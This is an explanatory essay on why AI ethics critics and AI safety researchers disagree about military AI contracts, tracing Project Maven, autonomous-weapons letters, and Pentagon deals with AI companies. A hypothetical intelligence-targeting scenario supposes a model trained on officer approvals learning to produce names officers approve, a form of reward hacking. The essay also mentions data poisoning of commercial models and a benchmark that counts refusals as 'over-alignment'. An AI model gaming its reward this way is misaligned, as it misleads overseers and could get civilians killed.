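# Military contracts as an alignment question: why AI's critics and safety researchers disagree

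## Who are the two groups, and why is a military contract an alignment question?

Armed forces have long used software to sort intelligence, and since 2018 they have increasingly bought it from companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence. That year, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a programme at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) that applied AI to drone footage. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over a demand for "any lawful use" of its models, with no further limits from the supplier.

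Two groups that worry about AI have judged these contracts differently. Fairness-focused critics, or critics, study the harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and civilian deaths, and the power behind it. Existential-risk-focused researchers, or safety researchers, work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, including one in which humans lose control of it. Academics usually call the critics' field AI ethics and the safety researchers' field AI safety.

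### Where the two groups come from

Safety research grew up largely outside university computer science. The news outlet Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described the field's best-known example of a dangerous AI, a machine that is given the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips and pursues it at the expense of everything else. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning such worries into engineering problems. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task, and distributional shift, where a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained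 on. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

Much of AI safety's early support came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Safety researchers still publish a lot on two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many of them work at AI companies or at non-profits close to them.

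The critics' field has older academic roots in the study of technology and society. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. An early landmark was *Gender Shades* (2018), which showed that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was more accurate for some groups than for others. The critics' two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018.

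Because of these origins, the two groups tend to explain AI failures differently. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective in the system, while critics tend to look at the institution around it and at the old inequities the system has encoded and enlarged. Roytburg and Miller also describe each group's standing complaint about the other. Critics object that speculation about future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting today. Safety researchers object that "justice" and "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

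The two groups differ in the source and size of their funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of mostly estimated figures, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety at $400 million in 2025, with $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the wealth of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists the funder's concerns as "misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems".

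States also fund safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history built on 323 recorded events, includes $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, so public money is a real part of the field's income. The history's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 looks doubtful, because it counts only itemised grants, and its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026, about $335 million, is less than the *Bulletin*'s figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone.

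Critics rely more on long-established American foundations. Ten of them pledged $500 million over five years in the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), though that money also has to cover the arts, education and labour. Individual critics' organisations receive much smaller grants. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* (February 2026) includes a larger grant that bears directly on military work, $2 million to AI Now for research on national security and AI. AI Now states that it does not let funders dictate its research or findings.

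Many people fit both descriptions or neither. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, uses the two labels "for the sake of convenience" and warns that researchers contest the terms and the borders are fluid. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts and, instead of using the two camps, grouped them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers. The technical group valued research with human subjects less and worked across disciplines less often, which suggests that some of the apparent dispute between ethics and safety is about methods.

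### How far apart the two fields are

Two studies have tried to measure the divide. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety keyword list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed if they came from both.

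They then looked at co-authorship among authors with at least two papers. In 83.1 per cent of the ties they counted, both people came from the same field. If two groups of these sizes mixed at random, the figure would be about half, so the separation is real. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in this network (51 per cent) had mixed records, which the 83.1 per cent figure obscures. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent) combine to exactly 83.1 if one counts only two categories, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed majority or to assign each of them to one field.

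Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because 1 per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. Their result on distance is firmer, with 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance.

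Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what the papers contain. They distinguish four ways in which one field can deal with the other:

- radical confrontation, which tries to discredit the other side;
- disengagement, which leaves the other side's positions alone;
- compartmentalised coexistence, which puts both sets of concerns next to each other without working through the differences;
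- critical bridging, which takes on a shared problem and keeps the disagreements in view.

Their collection holds 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics half contains every paper from the FAccT and AIES conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference, so they built that half by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it integrates the two.

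Disengagement accounted for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Of the remaining 163, 72 were classed as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 per cent against 0.34), a significant difference, but one based on only 26 papers against 6. The disengagement figure needs care too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on facial recognition that never mentions runaway AI gets the same score whether its writers despise the subject or were writing about something else. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, they at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores, and agreement became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

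As the usual picture of the two groups suggests, racial disparity, injustice and the lack of recourse against automated decisions appear almost entirely in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and self-improving systems in the safety papers. But both fields write about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. Among the 163 papers that deal with the other field, those that discuss competitive races largely agree that racing undermines safety precautions. They differ mainly on whether developers and states can ensure that promises to cooperate are kept.

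None of this settles what either group thinks about military work, because neither study surveyed anyone about it. A safety researcher who helped sell a model to the Pentagon and a colleague who resigned over the sale could look identical in both datasets. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out social media, LessWrong, funding and geopolitics, and people have fought over defence contracts mostly in open letters, staff meetings and the press. The studies give some reason to expect that the groups would argue past each other, but no reason to assume that everyone in a field holds the same view of a contract.

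### The two questions inside alignment

Papers in one field that engage with the other, whether constructively or confrontationally, often discuss alignment. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, roughly three in ten of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it, but this definition doesn't specify which people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. Direct alignment concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including harm the operator causes to others. They write that direct alignment mostly requires better engineering, while social alignment problems typically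 arise because what one party wants conflicts with what is good for the group. Better engineering on the operator's behalf doesn't remove that conflict, so somebody has to enforce norms on developers and operators.

Research has tended to focus on the direct question. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes a habit of imagining one machine and one human operator, partly because even that case is hard. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature review, found that papers on alignment still often don't clearly define the target population. In an interview quoted in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Bostrom defined alignment as matching AI systems to "what the people building them are seeking to achieve".

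A military contract makes that last definition hard to use, because the people who build the system no longer operate it. A company trains the model, including to refuse some requests, and an army runs it. A third group, the people who live where the army operates, is not party to the contract. When the company and the army disagree about a use, "aligned with the builder" and "aligned with the operator" become competing specifications, and the contract determines which one applies. "Any lawful use" is one answer to the social question, under which the operator's intentions override the builder's within the law. Another is a list of red lines, the uses that a company rules out in advance.

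The conflict already affects how people score models. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on military doctrine and rules of engagement, treats every refusal of a doctrinally valid prompt as a failure and calls the general risk "over-alignment". Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small Llama 3 model refused some questions about weapons control, apparently because words like "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered their violence filters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 hardly refused at all. These models are old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current ones. A company that wants its model to stay away from weapons could count the same refusals as successes, and testing can't settle which scoring rule is right.

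The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), doubts that engineers can solve the direct problem first and leave the social one to politicians. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) explains one reason: different targets need different data, which vary in cost and reliability. In a military setting, the imbalance would probably be severe. An army can record every proposal its officers accept or reject, and a supplier could train on that record, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what the people under surveillance would have wanted.

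### One system, two sets of questions

Suppose an intelligence unit runs a language model on a secret network. Each night it intercepts 40,000 phone messages from a contested district. The model translates them, boils each conversation down to two lines, connects phones to people and addresses, and gives the morning shift a list of twenty probable members of an armed group. An officer reads the summaries and approves or strikes out each name. Approved names go forward as targets. (Soldiers call this line of work ISTAR: intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.)

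One man is on the list because he told his cousin to bring the pipes on Thursday and to keep quiet about it. He may be moving rocket parts, or he may be a plumber who doesn't pay tax. A two-line summary has room for only one of these explanations, so the officer never sees the other.

A critic would first ask whose messages the 40,000 are, and whether anyone in the district could have objected to their collection. The critic would also ask whether the model works as well in the local dialect as in the standard language, or whether its mistakes fall mostly on one community. Then there is the question of who else is at the man's address when the missile arrives. If he was a plumber, the critic would ask who is responsible, because the officer relied on the summary, the unit relied on the supplier, and the supplier can point to the officer's approval.

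A safety researcher would first ask whether the tests the model passed resembled the conditions it now works in, such as whispered calls in a war zone. If the supplier trained it on lists that officers had approved, it may have learned to produce names that officers approve, whether or not they belong on the list. This is a form of reward hacking, and here it could get people killed. In a classified deployment the supplier normally cannot see how the military uses its model, so somebody inside the unit has to read the logs and be able to recognize signs of trouble. The researcher would also ask whether the unit could switch the model off halfway through an operation, or whether the analysts who once did the work by hand have all moved on. The last question is who gains control through the model, because one officer can now produce a list that once took two hundred analysts, any of whom might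 have refused to do the work or told others about it.

The two groups' lists overlap more than their literatures suggest. Both groups care about the misread message, and the safety researcher's last question is very close to what critics have always asked about power. They disagree about what would count as a fix. Gabriel distinguishes between a system that follows instructions, one that follows the intentions behind them and one that follows values. If the officer asked for a list of everyone in touch with the armed group, a model that followed the instruction literally would include the baker, while one that followed the officer's intention would list only fighters. If engineers perfected this second model, so that it never misread a message and always did what the officer meant, they would solve the direct problem. But the model would still compile a list of local journalists if the officer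 asked for one.

A third group, made up of officials and defence firms, wants suppliers to place few limits on military use. It believes the law and the chain of command already settle whose intentions count, and it regards a model that refuses a lawful order as a faulty product.

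## How did each group respond to military AI before 2026?

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was trying to build human-level AI. TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had gotten Google to promise that nobody would ever use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. The contract isn't public, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, did not dispute the promise when Perrigo (2025) asked him about it in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

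The leaders had also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work. The board met once, and a company-wide policy soon replaced it. That left a private promise between executives, which nobody outside the company could enforce.

### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

Safety researchers raised the question publicly a year later. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. GBH (2015) credited the idea to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

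The signers mainly argued that if one major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signers compared them to the Kalashnikov rifle. They also worried that a few researchers building AI weapons could set off a public backlash against their whole field.

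More than 20,000 people eventually signed the letter, including 2,981 researchers in AI and robotics. Its support extended well beyond the safety community, but that community was prominent among the signatories. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) names two co-founders of the Cambridge centre for existential risk who signed, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, and three of its advisers, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Russell. Hassabis also signed.

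The letter was narrower than its reputation suggests. It defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and it excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". The signers also thought AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians. Signing the letter was therefore consistent with selling the Pentagon software for spotting trucks in drone footage. The signers mentioned oppression, including the killing of a particular ethnic group, but mostly as a result of the weapons spreading. They did not object to the drone strikes the United States was already carrying out.

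Even this limited campaign met doubts among effective altruists. In 2017, after Musk and more than a hundred other experts had asked the United Nations for a ban, Bogosian argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the movement shouldn't put effort into stopping these weapons. In 2020, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was still trying to persuade the sceptics. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he reported a "strong impression" that parts of effective altruism doubted the issue's importance, though nobody had set out the case in detail.

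Aguirre argued that autonomous weapons are an early test of whether people can keep advanced AI safe, avoid arms races and govern the technology. This is a good reason for a safety researcher to care, but the weapons then matter largely as practice for something bigger. Someone with that motive could easily lose interest if another test seemed more useful.

### Project Maven and the objection to complicity

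Google signed an eighteen-month Project Maven contract in September 2017. CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018) describes Maven as the first deep-learning system that the US military used in operations. The software detected vehicles and other objects in "wide area motion imagery" (drone video that covers a large area at once), tracked their movements and passed the results to human analysts at the Pentagon.

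Google's staff found out about the Pentagon project and wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the letter in April 2018, when it had about 3,000 signatures, a number that later passed 4,000. The staff wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked for an end to the project and a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

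Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, because once the military had the technology it could easily use it for those tasks. They did not accept that Microsoft and Amazon doing the same work justified Google's involvement, and they said Google could not leave responsibility to the customer: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire.

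Academics backed them in May with a longer and more political letter. *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had 1,179 signatures by late June. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, headed the list, which also included Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects. The signers connected Maven to strikes in which the United States targets people because of patterns in surveillance footage, without knowing what those people have done. They questioned whether such strikes were legal and objected to counting adult men as militants by default.

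The academics added that "these problems cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms". If a military treats every adult man in a district as a fighter, a better detector will only find more of them. The 2015 signers had asked for humans to make targeting decisions, but humans already made them in these strikes, and the academics considered those decisions unjust.

Suchman told the Future of Life Institute that the greatest danger was more reliance on "profiling and guilt by association". Peter Asaro, another signer, asked in an article whether a global company with intimate access to billions of lives should strengthen one country's military dominance. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) worried more about procedure. It wanted safeguards that the public could see and found no sign of them in Google's arrangement.

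The 2015 signers feared an arms race that had not yet started, while the Maven protesters objected to drone warfare that was already killing people and to one company's part in it. But the academics also shared a fear very close to that of Russell and his co-signers. They expected commanders to trust the software more and more and to drop human review, after which drones could kill without supervision.

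The two groups were on good terms that spring. Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* covered the academics' letter sympathetically and told readers where to sign it. The institute also argued that no company can be sure a harmless program it builds for the military won't later help to kill someone. The letter's signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later became a leading voice on catastrophic risk, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had also signed in 2015. Russell, Tallinn and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, aren't among the first hundred names the committee listed, though more than a thousand others followed.

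At least a dozen Google employees resigned. On 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This met the protesting employees' first demand, but her division was still seeking a much larger Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

They got only part of the second. A week later, Google published principles for its AI work that included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue":

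- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but this list was much narrower. In the same post, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The list may not even have excluded Maven. Software that labels vehicles for an analyst arguably doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, and Google had insisted all along that the project was for "non-offensive uses only".

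### The 2018 pledge

After asking governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute turned to individuals and companies in July 2018. Signers of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The academics had used almost exactly the same words two months earlier, in the third of their demands to Google. Critics and safety researchers were asking for the same thing, at least on fully autonomous weapons.

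The two groups' reasons had also moved closer together. The pledge still warned of an arms race, but it opened with the moral claim that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. It then argued, much as critics might have, that nobody might be culpable for such a death and that linking these weapons to surveillance systems risked oppression.

More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals supported the pledge at its launch, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) recorded that all three of DeepMind's founders signed as individuals. Two of them later ran larger AI businesses. Hassabis has led the merged Google DeepMind since 2023, and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI before taking charge of Microsoft AI in 2024.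 Other signers included Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, and Jeff Dean, who later co-led Google's Gemini models.

These people would have great influence over whether their companies honoured the promise, but the promise placed few limits on companies that sold general-purpose software. Like the 2015 letter, it applied only to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it did not cover a model that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve. Most of the contracts that AI companies signed from 2024 onwards were for similar work, such as analysis, planning and intelligence.

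### The companies return to defence work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a narrower ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. The news site The Intercept noticed the change, and the critics it asked objected. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the change came while Israel was using AI systems to choose targets in Gaza. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later joined AI Now, said that OpenAI knew the dangers of military use well, because she had written about them with its researchers in 2022. Suchman, six years after Maven, doubted that a company could help a fighting force and still claim to have no role in weapons.

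Safety researchers were also unhappy with OpenAI that year, but for other reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May and complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. At Google in 2018, by contrast, people had resigned over the military contract itself.

The DeepMind staff who protested that same month are harder to assign to either group. Nearly 200 of them, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. They had read that Google supplied cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military, and that Israel used AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets. But they stressed that their letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", and based their objection on Google's principles and DeepMind's reputation for responsible AI.

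The signers asked management to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users from DeepMind's technology, and to create a body that would keep them out in future. At a staff meeting in June, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered that DeepMind would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Several Google workers told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did on its systems, which would make it very hard to check whether they followed those terms. By August, Google had met none of the three demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

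On 7 November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, and Amazon's cloud business. The partners would offer Claude, Anthropic's model, to US intelligence and defence agencies on a network cleared for secret information. Earlier that year, Anthropic had added exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship and weapons design.

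This deal put the two groups openly at odds, because Anthropic was the company most closely identified with AI safety. Timnit Gebru responded on X with sarcasm about how much these people cared about existential risk. Many critics saw the partnership as confirming their long-held suspicion that people could talk of distant catastrophe and still be comfortable selling tools for present wars. *Same Stance, Different Dance*, a 2026 essay by mayaakim that misdates the deal by four months, expresses the same suspicion by describing Anthropic as both the most safety-obsessed AI lab and the most hawkish.

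The clearest reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on whether models could deceive their developers. Hubinger wrote on LessWrong that the partnership was good, arguing that anyone worried about catastrophic risk has to deal with the US government and that trying to shut it out of AI wouldn't work. Hubinger said that deciding where to draw some lines would take careful thought, but that intelligence analysis was "definitely fine". Hubinger also warned against "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", in which a company has to prevent every possible government misuse of its models as well as a catastrophe.

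Hubinger disclosed his conflict of interest, and one employee's post can't represent a whole community, but it shows how far some safety researchers had moved since 2018. That year, the Future of Life Institute argued that no company could be sure its harmless military work would stay harmless. Hubinger thought the same uncertainty was worth accepting for influence over a more important problem.

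OpenAI followed in December 2024 by partnering with Anduril, a maker of military drones and other weapons. They planned to use OpenAI's models to help detect and shoot down hostile drones. Khlaaf, by then AI Now's chief AI scientist, objected that defensive weapons are still weapons and that an army can often use them to attack. In internal discussions reported by The Washington Post, some OpenAI employees asked how the company would stop Anduril from using the technology against crewed aircraft. Managers answered that the agreement covered only defensive systems.

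On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, defended the new version. In the interview with Perrigo that April, he cited a more dangerous world and the spread of freely available models. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

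The 2018 text doesn't support him. It applied that test only to technologies that might cause harm in general. It listed weapons and unlawful surveillance separately and ruled them out regardless of benefit. Google's change allowed it to weigh uses it had previously refused to consider.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company was erasing the work of the many people who had fought for those limits. She expected it to start building technology that could kill. This time Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent figure on the safety side, also criticised the reversal. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

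The largest contracts came in 2025. The Pentagon awarded one to OpenAI in June and announced three more on 14 July, to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, for building prototypes of advanced AI for national security. Days before the July announcement, xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who belongs to neither group, wrote to the Pentagon in September to ask why it had chosen xAI.

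That same week, safety researchers Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing its newest model without publishing a proper account of its safety tests. Their own employers had just taken the same kind of military contract, and their criticism would have applied equally if xAI had no military customers.

The Future of Life Institute kept organising open letters during these two years, but on other subjects. A month after OpenAI dropped its military ban, the institute and a group of former statesmen asked world leaders to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. In September 2025, two months after the Pentagon awards, it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. More than 130,000 people have signed. The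 institute's one-sentence summary of that demand does not mention armies or the companies' contracts with them.

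## Why do fairness-focused critics oppose the contracts?

The Google staff and academics who protested in 2018 objected mainly to Google's complicity in drone warfare. Critics still make that argument, but since 2024 they have added others. The most detailed come from Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who write about engineering standards and national security at least as much as justice.

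### The wrong weapons

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers were guarding against the wrong military use of AI. Policy had focused on the risk that someone might use a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while armies were using AI to find, watch and choose targets (ISTAR).

Their main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model had passed the general threshold, so armed forces could use the existing ones without anyone having to report anything. Khlaaf and colleagues also doubted that the amount of computing is a good measure of what a model can do, since developers had already matched the performance of large models with far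 less. They were equally skeptical of proposals to keep model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) secret, because attackers can recover training data and some of the model's parameters by sending it queries and studying the answers.

Khlaaf and her co-authors point to Gaza as an example of the harm done by ISTAR. Israel used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy there to select and track targets from personal information, and the resulting strikes killed many civilians. They acknowledge that none of these systems is a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that companies now sell to the Pentagon. But companies were already offering foundation models for similar work. Microsoft had suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised software that would write targeting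 reports from public sources.

Khlaaf and colleagues then connect these military uses to ordinary commercial data. Developers train foundation models on material scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, much of it about private individuals. Nobody treats this information as dangerous the way they treat data about pathogens. Developers also can't easily remove it later, because trying to make a model "unlearn" one person's data can allow an attacker to reconstruct it. They conclude that AI has become "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists". Foreign governments can use the same models, so on this view the companies are spreading a military technology without export controls.

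They also argue that commercial models are a security risk. These models depend on billions of web pages and on many workers who label data and rate answers. A saboteur could plant poisoned pages or give malicious ratings, and a military buyer would have no way to trace the damage, although military engineering normally requires a record of where every component came from. The US Navy's chief information officer had warned of "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and advised against using them in operations. The three therefore suggest that the military may need to keep its systems separate from commercial models, which would rule out most of the contracts that AI companies have signed. They add that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract its data.

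The part of this argument about ISTAR has held up well. In 2024, choosing targets with general-purpose models was still mostly a sales pitch, but by 2026 journalists were reporting that American forces had used Claude in operations against Venezuela and Iran. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026), a visual guide made with a group that monitors civilian casualties, presents AI as part of every stage of an attack. Khlaaf described the problem to Democracy Now! as a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws that it passes on to the next. She added that people tend to accept a recommendation without checking the evidence for it.

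The part about personal data is weaker. In the Primer example, the model gets the information from documents supplied by its user. The same is true of another of the paper's examples, in which a facial recognition service finds web pages about a stranger and a language model extracts the person's name and job. Removing personal data from the training set would not have prevented either. An army that intercepts phone messages needs a model that can read the local dialect, and it makes little difference whether the training data included any particular person.

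A safety researcher would also object to the paper dismissing CBRN weapons as "hypothetical". A single engineered pandemic could kill more people than any targeting system, and the point of regulating such weapons is to act before there is an example. Khlaaf and colleagues give good reasons to think that the rules missed ISTAR, but governments could have regulated it without paying less attention to biology.

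### What counts as safe enough

The second argument is about the word "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) write as safety engineers and start with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the formal analysis of risk during the Cold War. Engineers in his tradition distinguish between risk tolerance, how much risk a society will put up with, and a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a much stricter design target, roughly a hundredth of the smallest risk people face from natural hazards.

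Starr also thought that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, leaving elected representatives and regulators to decide whether it is acceptable. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts decided this too. Khlaaf and West think AI companies and safety organisations have made that decision themselves. No public body has decided how many wrongful deaths an AI targeting system may cause, so the companies have used their own judgement.

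Other industries express such decisions as numbers. Engineers often use four safety integrity levels, each of which sets a maximum chance that a system will fail when somebody needs it. To see what the levels would mean here, take an intelligence unit that lists twenty suspected fighters a night, or 7,300 a year, and count each wrongly listed person as one failure:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure each time | Wrong names in a year |
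|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1 to 10 per cent | 73 to 730 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 per cent | 7 to 73 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | 0.7 to 7 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.001 to 0.01 per cent | 0.07 to 0.7 |

This translation is rough because engineers designed the levels for protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. But it shows what a contract leaves out when it promises "responsible" AI without giving a number.

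Once somebody has set a threshold, the supplier has to show that the system meets it, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. Military testers similarly check that a system meets its specification and does its job in the field without unacceptable risk. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft for particular conditions rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West therefore see little value in showing that a model does well on puzzles or general knowledge if the buyer wants it to pick targets. They note that Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls even though such models were known to be worse in Arabic. Israel also estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, which missed children without phones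 and anyone whose battery had run out.

They call AI companies' use of these methods "safety revisionism". Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas engineers set the target first and then use the safety case to show whether the system meets it. Other companies make claims that are too vague to test, such as a promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe". The deeper complaint is about alignment itself. Safety engineers ask whether a system harms anyone, including harm it does by working exactly as intended, so a perfectly aligned targeting system could fail their test.

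Khlaaf and West argue that talk of extinction lowers safety standards by changing which risks seem acceptable. If the worst outcome is that China builds the most powerful AI first, then delay looks more dangerous than an unreliable system, and the deaths that system causes look acceptable. One of the texts they cite is a January 2025 article about keeping America's lead in AI, co-written by Dario Amodei. They also think the new vocabulary helped the people who want no safeguards at all. Once "safety" had come to mean speculation about rogue machines, Vice President JD Vance could dismiss it as "hand-wringing" while praising reliable power plants, even though their reliability comes from safety engineering.

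They show that companies use engineering terms loosely and that the Pentagon prefers quick trials to slow certification. Their claims about cause and effect are less persuasive. They don't show that an argument about extinction led any official to approve a system, and generals had wanted AI quickly since Maven. They also treat the arms race and existential risk as a single narrative, though many safety researchers have feared such a race since at least the 2015 letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found broad agreement in papers from both fields that racing undermines precautions. The charge fits Amodei, who wants democracies to stay ahead, much better than it fits people who want to stop the race.

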